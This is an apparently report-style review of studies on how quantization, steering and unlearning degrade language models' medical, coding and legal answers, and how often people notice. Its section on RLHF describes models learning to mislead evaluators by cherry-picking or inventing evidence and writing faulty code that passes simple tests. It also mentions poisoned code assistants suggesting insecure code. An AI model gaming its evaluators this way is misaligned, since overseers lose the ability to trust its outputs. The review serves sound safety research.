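With a good method, 4-bit compression often lowers a medical model's exam scores by only a point or two. *MedPsy* (2026) introduces small medical models and compares several storage formats. A common 4-bit format lowered the average score by 0.81 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.73 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Another 4-bit format lowered it by 1.02 and 1.70 points, respectively.

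These small losses depend on a preparatory step that uses sample text to find the most important weights. In the common format, the step raised the smaller model's score by 4.69 points on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Two model files in the same format can therefore differ by several points, depending on whether their makers used this step.

*Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* reports a similar loss for Phi-4, whose MedQA score fell from 64.8% to 62.8% at 4 bits. On PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, it scored 61.0% before compression, 53.2% at 8 bits and 60.2% at 4 bits. Rounding errors are larger at 4 bits, so rounding alone is unlikely to explain the drop at 8 bits.

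Twagirayezu and Mitra report much larger losses. They compressed five models with GPTQ and found that 8-bit copies scored almost the same as the originals on exams, while some 4-bit copies did much worse. Their headline figure is a 19.7% loss for BioMistral-7B, a model with extra medical training, on the Indian entrance exam questions in MedMCQA. That percentage is relative to the model's own starting score. The scores themselves were:

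| Model | MedQA, 16-bit | MedQA, 4-bit | MedMCQA, 16-bit | MedMCQA, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 17.8% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 58.9% | 29.7% | 29.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 41.0% | 41.3% | 21.3% | 17.1% |
| Meditron-7B | 27.7% | 27.7% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Med42-8B | 61.0% | 56.9% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

BioMistral lost 4.2 points on MedMCQA, but its score was already below the 25% expected from guessing. Llama's score was also already below 25%, even though it got more than half of the MedQA questions right. A model with that much medical knowledge should beat guessing on another medical exam, so the MedMCQA scores probably reflect a fault in the format or the scoring.

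Meditron's results look wrong for a different reason. It scored exactly 50.0% at all three precisions on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, which is the score a model would get by giving the same answer every time. If Meditron did that, compression couldn't have lowered its score.

Twagirayezu and Mitra tried to repair Med42 by compressing it again with medical exam questions as the sample text. Its MedMCQA score more than doubled, to 56.1%, but its MedQA score fell sharply, to 26.6%. Both scores are close to Meditron's, so the same problem may explain the apparent recovery, and Med42 may have started to repeat one answer.

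The MedQA columns are more believable. Med42 lost 4 points at 4 bits, and the other models lost less than one point or nothing.

Exams may also miss damage to written answers. Twagirayezu and Mitra used 150 conversations from HealthBench, a test for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. Llama's score fell from 49.4% to 38.0% when it was compressed to 4 bits, although its MedQA score had hardly changed. But each model graded its own answers, so a score could change because compression had made the model a harsher or more lenient grader. The researchers say self-grading probably explains why Med42's score rose from 30.0% to 32.8%, and it could explain Llama's fall too.

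The paper's most alarming result is that Qwen's score on emergency conversations fell from 28.9% to 21.2%. The paper calls this result preliminary because it is based on only 19 conversations. Qwen also refused fewer harmful medical requests after compression (30.7%, down from 37.3%), a change that its exam scores did not reflect.

### Answers that lose their supporting evidence

Kim and colleagues, whose compressed models kept the same overall accuracy, also tested whether the models' explanations still supported their answers. Each model chose an option and wrote an explanation. The researchers then removed any phrase that gave the choice away and asked the same model to work out the answer from the question, the options and the explanation. The table shows how often it arrived back at its own choice, averaged over four models:

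| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Choice recovered before | Choice recovered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedExQA | 50.9% | 47.1% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| MedExpQA | 31.8% | 36.8% | 90.4% | 56.5% |
| ChallengeClinicalQA | 28.1% | 27.0% | 88.2% | 86.2% |

The compressed models were more accurate on MedExpQA, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would have preferred them, but their explanations often no longer led to their answers. Llama-3-8B changed the most. Its accuracy rose from 24.8% to 34.9%, but the share of choices it could recover fell from 100% to 49%.

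This is some of the closest evidence for the hazard, because the usual check improved while the explanations got worse. But the evidence is narrow, and the losses on the other two tests were only 2 to 4 points. The MedExpQA scores imply a test of about 125 questions, so a rise of 5 points is about six answers per model. The compressed model both wrote and read each explanation, so a low score could mean that it had become worse at reading explanations.

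The compression was severe, reducing the weights, activations and the model's working memory of earlier text all to 4 bits. Kim and colleagues largely repaired the explanations by adding two penalties to the compression procedure. The penalties keep the compressed model close to the original on phrases that support the answer. On MedExpQA, the repaired models recovered 88.5% of their choices, and their accuracy returned to 31.5%.

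The repair also improved the content of the explanations. When the original model, the ordinary compressed copy and the repaired copy all chose the same option, the repaired copy's explanation kept 5.3 points more of the original's clinical claims than the ordinary copy's did. Its share of unsupported claims was 4.7 points lower. These are averages across models, and for most individual models the difference could be due to chance.

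The damage from another compression method, OmniQuant, would have been easy to notice. Mistral-7B's accuracy on MedExQA fell from 64.5% to 30.3%, and the share of choices it could recover fell from 94.7% to 53.4%.

### Token probabilities in clinical classification

A clinic might use a model's probabilities to decide which cases a specialist should see. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested how compressing a model affects these probabilities. The test used 300 synthetic case descriptions of oral cancer, mucocele (a harmless cyst) and atrophic glossitis (a smooth, inflamed tongue). Quantizing Mistral-7B to 4 bits with AWQ lowered its AUROC from 98.1 to 93.5 and raised its expected calibration error from 0.15 to 0.26.

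AUROC is the chance, here on a scale from 0 to 100, that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 2 in 100 to between 6 and 7 in 100. Sharma and colleagues attribute this fall in AUROC to distorted token probabilities.

The rise in ECE doesn't prove that the compressed model became overconfident, because ECE counts underconfidence and overconfidence alike. On the same cases, an unaltered Llama-3.1-8B was right 98.6% of the time and had an ECE of 0.12. A model that is almost always right can't be overconfident by 12 points, so most of its error must have been underconfidence. Mistral's error could also be underconfidence, in which case a clinic would refer too many patients, which is undesirable but safer than referring too few.

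The experiment also covers one model and one method, on cases written to contain clear evidence for the diagnosis. Results on real patient notes could be better or worse.

Sharma and colleagues propose a method that depends less on token probabilities. The model writes typical descriptions of each diagnosis, and software compares them with the patient's description. This method reached an AUROC of 100 with the 4-bit model, but it can still be confidently wrong. The researchers reviewed its 12 errors on the 300 cases and found that all were cancers it had classified as mucoceles, with an average probability of 89% on the wrong diagnosis.

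### A calibration ranking that reverses

Calibration figures also depend on how researchers combine token probabilities into a single confidence score. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) had versions of Mistral-7B classify sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. Each category name is three to five tokens long. One scoring rule adds the log probabilities of these tokens, and another averages them.

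Suppose each of the three tokens in "RESULTS" has a log probability of −1, and each of the five in "CONCLUSIONS" has −0.8. If these are the only two options and the scores are summed, the totals are −3 and −4, and the model would choose "RESULTS" with 73% confidence. If the scores are averaged, they are −1 and −0.8, and the model would choose "CONCLUSIONS" with 55% confidence. Summing penalises long labels. Averaging removes that penalty but also brings the scores closer together, which lowers confidence.

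The choice of rule changed the accuracy of the two adapted models, BioMistral and Mistral Instruct, by at most 1.4 points. But it reversed which of them looked better calibrated. These are their ECE figures, averaged over two prompts:

| Model | Added, 16-bit | Added, 4-bit | Averaged, 16-bit | Averaged, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.278 | 0.314 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.099 | 0.085 |

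Even the apparent effect of quantization on BioMistral depends on the rule. At 4 bits, its calibration seems to improve when the logarithms are added and to get worse when they are averaged, so someone could use the same answers to argue that compression is harmless or that it is dangerous.

Compression had little effect on accuracy. Compressing the two adapted models to 8 bits changed their scores by at most 1.1 points, and the 4-bit results were mixed. Changing the prompt shifted accuracy by 3 to 18 points, depending on the model.

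Rasmussen and Qin acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They selected the two main prompts using examples from the test set and a preliminary scoring program that could skip the first token of a label. They ran Mistral Instruct without its usual chat format. They give no margins of error for ECE, so the small differences between 16 and 4 bits may be noise. They also didn't check whether the reversal would persist after temperature scaling under each rule. Sorting sentences also differs from clinical work, so the study is better evidence about how to measure calibration than about risk to patients.

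Using single letters as labels avoids the problem of unequal length, but in five of nine such setups, BioMistral gave every sentence the same label.

### Stated confidence on gastroenterology questions

Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, gave 48 models 300 questions from a specialist self-assessment exam and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer. The best commercial model, GPT-o1 preview, got 81.6% right with an average confidence of 9.15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 74.0% right with 8.60. Four open models appear both in a standard version and in a quantized one:

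| Model | Quantized to | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, quantized | Confidence, standard | Confidence, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 bits | 43.3% | 30.4% | 8.54 | 8.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8 bits | 30.9% | 32.5% | 8.66 | 9.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5 bits | 33.1% | 35.2% | 8.89 | 8.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 bits | 44.6% | 45.3% | 8.33 | 8.40 |

After 8-bit quantization, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell by 13 points while its stated confidence rose slightly. This looks like a clear example of a degraded but confident model, but the other three models did slightly better after quantization, and 8-bit quantization rarely does so much harm elsewhere.

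Naderi and colleagues didn't design their study as a controlled test of quantization. They ran the models on several web services and local machines over several months, with a setting that adds randomness to the answers. Some models also left out the confidence score or ran out of space before giving it. The margin of error around the quantized Llama 3's average confidence is almost three times as wide as the standard version's, which suggests that the quantized version gave far fewer usable scores. The same problems may explain some of its lower accuracy.

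The table shows that stated confidence stayed between 8 and 9.1 whether the model got 30% or 45% of the questions right. For Llama 3, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones by stated confidence was 0.478 in the standard version and 0.472 in the quantized one, where 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence was already useless for this before quantization, so quantization couldn't make it much worse. Even the best of the 48 models reached only 0.626.

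Naderi and colleagues tested the models in 2024, when some were already a generation old. The newer models tended to be better calibrated. A clinic that still runs one of the small, older models shouldn't expect the model's stated confidence to fall if compression has damaged it.

### Steering on medical questions

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B while it answered 1,273 MedQA questions. The aim was to correct errors, not to make the model safer, but the side effects are relevant to both. Liu looked at questions that the model got right in at least six of ten attempts and wrong in the others, usually after long reasoning. The model evidently had the knowledge to answer these questions, so steering might have corrected the errors.

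A simple classifier could partly recognise these failures from the model's activations. It was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type. Liu turned such signals into steering vectors and tried 29 settings, but none noticeably changed the model's accuracy. Nine settings on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

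One other vector, which captured the general difference between correct and incorrect answers, had a large effect, but steering with it lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Deleting the information about these failures from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions made almost no difference.

Liu attributes this to heavy overlap between the signal for failure and what the model uses to answer the question. About 88% of each failure vector lay along the general direction between incorrect and correct answers. If this explanation is right, a developer can't assume that adding a vector that separates good answers from bad ones will produce good answers. Exam scores don't measure how the extra wrong answers would have sounded to a doctor.

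### Unlearning patients and hazardous science

Unlearning is useful in medicine because patients may ask to have their data removed. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on 8,820 anonymised patient notes and on questions about them. They then used four methods to make it forget between 5% and 25% of the patients, and scored its answers about the remaining patients from 0 to 1.

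After gradient ascent with a retain term made the model forget up to 15% of patients chosen at random, it still scored about 0.9 on the remaining patients. When the forgotten patients all had the same disease, the score dropped to between 0.4 and 0.7. Davoudi and colleagues conclude that forgetting some patients weakens a model's knowledge of others with the same disease.

A second method, KL-Min, is an exception to this pattern. It scored near zero after forgetting random patients, because the model printed repeated tokens, but between 0.4 and 0.7 after forgetting patients with a shared disease. RMU and SimNPO preserved most knowledge of the remaining patients but forgot very little when the patients to be forgotten were random.

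Any doctor would notice repeated tokens. Scores in the middle of the range are more worrying but harder to interpret, because they combine overlap in wording, factual agreement and variety of vocabulary. Suppose a hospital removes 400 cancer patients' data from its model, and a doctor then asks which drug one of the remaining cancer patients received. The combined score can't distinguish an answer that names a different cancer drug, which would look normal but be wrong, from one that says only "chemotherapy", which would be vague but true.

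Removing hazardous scientific knowledge from a model can also affect its knowledge of related subjects. *SoSBench* (2025) reports that two models complied with slightly fewer dangerous requests after RMU removed biology and chemistry knowledge, mainly because they became worse at biology. Their scores on science-heavy general exams also fell. The study didn't use clinical questions, so it gives reason for concern about medicine but doesn't measure any damage there.

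### Unlearning that reduces confident errors

In programming, unlearning has removed many confident errors. Language models that write code sometimes tell users to install software packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices a recurring invented name can publish a malicious package under that name for people to install. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) trained two DeepSeek-Coder models to stop inventing package names.

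The procedure, called adaptive unlearning, starts by having the model write code and list the packages the code needs. Software checks each name against a copy of PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. Training then raises the probability of names that exist, lowers the probability of invented ones, and keeps the probabilities of all other text close to the original model's. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the cycle starts again.

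One prompt asked for a fast web framework that supports the WSGI and ASGI standards. The unaltered model recommended "wsgi" and "asgi", plausible package names that it had invented. During training, the probabilities of these names fell towards zero, and those of two real packages, uvicorn and wsgiref, rose to near certainty.

The researchers compared the method with gradient ascent and with partial model collapse, which trains a model on a selection of its own outputs:

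| Model | Method | Invented packages | Average on coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| 7B | Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| 7B | Partial model collapse | 11.8% | 51.7% |
| 7B | Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6% |
| 16B | None | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| 16B | Gradient ascent | 13.8% | 77.4% |
| 16B | Partial model collapse | 16.7% | 67.8% |
| 16B | Adaptive unlearning | 6.1% | 73.2% |

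An intervention can therefore make a model more reliable, at least on the errors it targets. The smaller model's average performance did not fall as a result. The larger model lost 4 points on coding tests, while gradient ascent achieved about two thirds of the improvement on that model with almost no loss in performance.

The starting rates are higher than a typical programmer would see, because the researchers picked 20 prompts that often produced invented packages. The 40 test prompts were rewordings of those 20, so the results don't show how far the improvement extends to unrelated tasks. The registry check confirms only that a package exists, not that it does what the code needs or is safe.

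The change may also reach beyond package names. In the smaller model, next-token probabilities shifted by 1.42 (measured by KL divergence) for package recommendations, 0.99 for following general instructions and only 0.08 for code. The researchers emphasise the contrast between packages and code, but the figure for general instructions suggests that the model's other answers also changed a good deal. The coding tests would not show whether those answers got worse.

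### What tests and compilers catch

The same results show how a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems with tests for each, and HumanEval+ adds stricter tests to the same problems. The reported percentages convert into these counts:

| Model | Passed ordinary tests | Also passed stricter tests | Failed only the stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
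| 7B, unaltered | 109 | 102 | 7 |
| 7B, adaptive unlearning | 120 | 106 | 14 |
| 16B, unaltered | 133 | 123 | 10 |
| 16B, adaptive unlearning | 120 | 114 | 6 |

The smaller model solved more problems after unlearning, but it also wrote twice as many programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the stricter ones. The larger model changed in the opposite direction. The counts are so small that chance could explain both changes. Still, a developer who ran only the ordinary tests would have overestimated the smaller model's improvement, which was 11 problems on those tests and 4 on the stricter ones.

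Different tools catch different mistakes. A parser rejects code that breaks the language's syntax rules, and compilers for many languages also reject code that uses a number where text is required. The parser accepts an invented package name because it is as well formed as a real one. The installer reports that the package doesn't exist, unless an attacker has registered the name.

A test suite catches faulty logic only in the situations it covers. Security flaws are harder to catch, because an insecure program often does everything the user asked for. For example, code that pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command can return the right results in every ordinary test and still let an attacker read the whole database.

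In quantized models, longer answers tend to flip more often, as Dutta and colleagues found with school mathematics. Code is also long, and small changes can break it, so many programs might flip. Tests would catch many of the programs that stopped working, but they would be much less useful for detecting that a quantized copy had become slightly more prone to security flaws.

### Legal research with ordinary models

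The best-known legal failure, *Mata v. Avianca*, involved an ordinary chatbot. Lawyers bringing an injury claim against an airline filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers told the court two weeks later that they couldn't find most of the cases. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers responsible and their firm.

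Specialised research tools search a legal database before they answer, which makes such inventions less likely, but they still make mistakes. Magesh, Surani and colleagues, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that between 17% and 33% of answers contained false statements or cited sources that didn't support them. The companies may have improved these products since, so the figures are a rough guide to the background error rate and may be too high for current versions.

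Any damage from an intervention would add to errors like these and might be hard to notice among them. Even if about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, lawyers who had learned where the old version was unreliable would face new errors where they had reason to trust it.

A legal tool steered to rely on supplied documents, like the models Goyal and Daumé tested, might repeat a rule from an old decision in its search results, even if the model had learned in training that a higher court later overruled it. This error would be harder to spot than an invented case because the citation would be real and the quotation accurate.

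If a developer used copyright unlearning to remove a commercial textbook on contract law, the model might also become less accurate about the statutes and judgments that the textbook quotes and explains, because damage from unlearning tends to spread to related text. This is a prediction from Su and colleagues' experiments on encyclopedia passages. Researchers could test it by asking the model about the same statutes before and after the removal and checking its quotations word for word.

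### How soon a wrong answer shows itself

Programming gives the fastest feedback. A missing package stops an installation within seconds, and a good test suite exposes many logical errors within minutes. The programmer can then ask for a correction before anyone depends on the code. Security flaws are the main exception, because they can stay hidden until an attacker finds them.

In law, anyone with access to a legal database can check in a few minutes whether a case exists, and an opposing lawyer has a strong reason to do so. Errors of interpretation take longer to find, because the reader has to study the decision and know the surrounding law. Much legal work also has no opponent to check it. A badly drafted contract clause may cause no trouble for years, until the parties disagree about what it means.

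Feedback on a model's errors is often slowest and least clear in medicine. A pharmacist or prescribing software may catch an impossible dose the same day, but a cancer that a model has classified as a harmless cyst can go untreated for months. Patients also sometimes recover despite bad advice or get worse despite good advice, so a doctor who relied on a damaged model might never find out which of its answers were wrong.

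## Studies of whether people notice and trust wrong answers

A damaged model's wrong answer does harm only if someone believes it. Researchers have run many experiments on when people believe wrong answers from AI, but nearly all used ordinary model errors or errors the researchers planted. Hardly any used a steered, unlearned or quantized model.

### How lay people judge an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation if its answer is right. In the study, 301 people in the United States read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People tended to overestimate this accuracy when they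 read the models' default explanations. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference between what models know and what people think they know.

Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to check the explanations, so they relied mainly on the explanations as evidence. A damaged model that can still write at length would raise people's confidence in the same way.

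*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found the same weakness in medicine. Lay people rated medical answers from doctors and AI, including low-accuracy AI answers. They found the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. On average, they rated the low-accuracy answers slightly higher, though not significantly.

In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people rated how willing they were to act on advice about traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT-4o wrote some of the advice and British lawyers wrote the rest. People could tell the two apart but still favoured the model's advice. That may have been reasonable, since the researchers didn't plant errors in it. The study shows that people are willing to rely on a model for legal advice, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a false statement of the law.

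### Automation bias and a good track record

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against better evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A pharmacist who relies on a damaged model to spot drug interactions could make an error of omission even if everything the model wrote was true. Most experiments measure only errors of commission.

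A good track record gives people a sensible reason to defer to a model. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure of one of two possible diagnoses, and a model that has been right 95% of the time picks the other. If their errors are independent, there is an 83% chance that the model is right, and the doctor should change her mind. Now suppose a developer has quietly altered the model and its accuracy has dropped to 78%. The chance that the model is right falls to 47%, but the doctor knows only its old record and will still defer.

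Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of a track record directly. In their third experiment, 420 students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then got advice on four of them from an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others didn't. The fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly with great confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always recommended the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer:

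| Advice | Assistant had been right | Assistant had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, a good record made the assistant's later error much more persuasive, but without feedback its record made no significant difference. Careful users who checked a model's early answers and found them correct may therefore be the most exposed if it quietly gets worse.

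Four questions is a short record, and Jones and colleagues stress that trust in the assistants mostly started high and fell when errors were revealed. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students were unsure about the final question, and about 90% switched to the assistant's answer regardless of its record, so a good record could not have raised that figure much. Even students who had just seen the assistant make four errors followed it 61% of the time on questions they were unsure about.

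These assistants were also more persuasive than a damaged model is likely to be, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for its assigned answer as effectively as possible. The one-line hints gave no argument and persuaded far fewer students. A damaged model that explains its answer as usual would probably be more persuasive than the hints but less persuasive than the assistants.

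An experiment with radiologists came closer to testing what happens when a trusted tool suddenly gets worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

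| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much of the loss came from seeing them first. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

### Do experts catch errors in their own field?

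The contrary view is that experts catch most of a model's errors in their own field, so lay users are mainly the ones at risk. The best support comes from a study of nearly 800 people published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, participants diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Among lay people, explanations from a language model raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

 

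*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* also supports optimism about experts. Physicians in that study made 1,680 diagnoses of rare orthopaedic diseases before and after help from a language model. They corrected 435 wrong diagnoses and abandoned no right ones. This is less reassuring if the model was rarely wrong when the physician was right, because the physicians would then have had little bad advice to resist.

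Doctors did worse in other trials. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises one in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. For one group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. That group had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than the group given error-free suggestions. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect.

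*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw biased output from a model, and that showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. The physicians tended to rate the biased output as neutral or poor, so they may have sensed a problem without being able to correct it. The estimates are very imprecise.

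In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether a measurement on tissue samples was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a right judgment in 38. Time pressure didn't make them abandon right judgments more often, but it made their estimates less accurate.

Those 38 losses give an automation bias rate of about 7%. This can't be compared directly with the much higher mammogram figures, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, while the mammogram figures cover only cases with wrong advice. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors follow it in 70% of those, the first method gives 7% and the second gives 70%.

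Experts seem to resist wrong advice better than lay people, but how well they resist it depends on what they already know. A family doctor who asks a model about an unfamiliar drug may have little to check the answer against, and people often consult a model because they don't know the answer.

### Programmers and insecure code

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022) gave programmers security tasks with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex. Those with the assistant were more likely to introduce vulnerabilities on most tasks, and more likely to rate their insecure answers as secure. Participants who put more work into their requests were more likely to write secure code.

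Later results are less clear. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), the group without the assistant had lower security scores on one problem and was also less confident, so confidence loosely matched quality on that problem. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), nobody wrote fully secure code with or without AI, yet most participants were confident that they had. On one task, three people without the assistant and one with it recognised that their code was insecure. On the other task, five without it and two with it did. Programmers are evidently overconfident about security even without AI, and these counts are too small to show whether an assistant makes them more overconfident.

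*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) studied developers working with models deliberately corrupted to suggest insecure code. Participants had little confidence that they understood their code for encryption and network tasks, but most found the tasks fairly easy. People who use a tool to finish work they don't understand are poorly equipped to notice when the tool gets worse. The lab study compared two kinds of assistant with no assistant, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the corruption.

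### People's reactions to altered models

The study that best addresses the gap in the evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers from models before and after this training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, and they saw the model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

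| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before | After | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | | up 18.3 points |

The training barely changed how often the models were right, but human evaluators approved their outputs more often. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. Evaluators also became more confident in their mistaken approvals.

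Errors caused by quantization or unlearning may be less persuasive than those caused by RLHF, which rewards whatever convinces a rater. But most chat models have already had this kind of training, and quantizing one could remove some of its knowledge while leaving its persuasive style. None of these studies tested that combination.

Some evidence suggests that people can notice the effects of quantization. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), 48 people rated explanations written by three models and their quantized copies. Averaged across the models, the trustworthiness rating was 3.42 for the originals and 3.05 for the copies, and the coherence rating was 3.38 and 3.07. Part of the difference may be chance, because 8-bit GPTQ copies scored slightly lower than 4-bit ones, even though rounding to 8 bits changes a model far less. Ratings from language models used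 as judges didn't agree with the human ratings.

In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), people compared outputs from a 103-billion-parameter model and its quantized copies. On the harder set of prompts, the 4-bit copy won about 42% of comparisons in French and Japanese and 46% in English, where 50% would mean no difference. Ordinary users see only one answer, so they can't make this comparison. In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026), raters ranked 4-bit models about as highly as unquantized ones.

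In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a Llama-3 model toward six emotions and collected over 7,000 ratings of its text from 190 people. The text stayed comprehensible up to a steering strength of about 0.15, which was usually enough to strengthen the intended emotion. Beyond that, the text became harder to follow. This fits the idea that mild steering leaves no visible sign of damage, but the study didn't test whether the text was accurate.

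The results with planted errors should carry over to fluent mistakes from damaged models, because a reader can't tell whether a researcher or a rounding error produced a false sentence. We can infer little from them about garbled answers. Planted errors are also far more frequent than the errors most damage causes. Twelve of 40 mammogram suggestions were wrong, whereas good 4-bit quantization changes only a few answers in a hundred from right to wrong. Rarer errors do less harm in total, but users have fewer chances to notice that something has changed.

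### What helps, and what it costs

Wording that expresses doubt can help people notice wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations in low-, medium- and high-confidence language. When the wording matched the model's token probabilities, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Basing an answer's wording on the model's probabilities works only if those probabilities still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones after the intervention. In tests by Proskurina and colleagues, quantized models were about as confident in their wrong answers as the originals were, so the wording would have sounded just as sure. A confidence score shown beside the answer would have the same problem. Even when calibration is perfect, expressing doubt can lead users to reject correct answers. If a model hedges on answers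 that are 60% likely to be right, a user who rejects them all will reject six correct answers in every ten.

Training alone seems insufficient, since the 44 physicians had 20 hours of it and still did worse with flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

Having people decide before they see the AI's answer looks more promising. In the dermatology study, even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. But deciding first takes more time, and people tend to avoid extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took more effort.

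*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the doctor made a diagnosis. A second copy of the same damaged model would be a poor check on the first, because both may make the same errors.

Measures that make people more sceptical also make them reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with an image-reading AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were right in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted its advice and in only 31.7% of those where they rejected it. They corrected 384 errors and lost 46 correct diagnoses. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and West Point cadets in 3.9%, but both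 groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

The dermatology figures allow a rough estimate of when the AI's explanations help lay people. If the gain of 13 when the AI is right and the loss of 21 when it is wrong are percentage points, the explanations help on average as long as the AI is right more than 62% of the time. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 75% would cut the average gain from 9.6 points to 4.5, but users would still do better than if they ignored the AI.

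## Cases from deployed systems

Researchers can compare an altered model with the original, but customers of a commercial service usually can't, because the company runs the model on its own computers and they see only the answers. Most evidence about deployed systems therefore comes from company statements and users' suspicions, which reveal less about accuracy than the experiments do. In the main case, a company deliberately weakened some answers.

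### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

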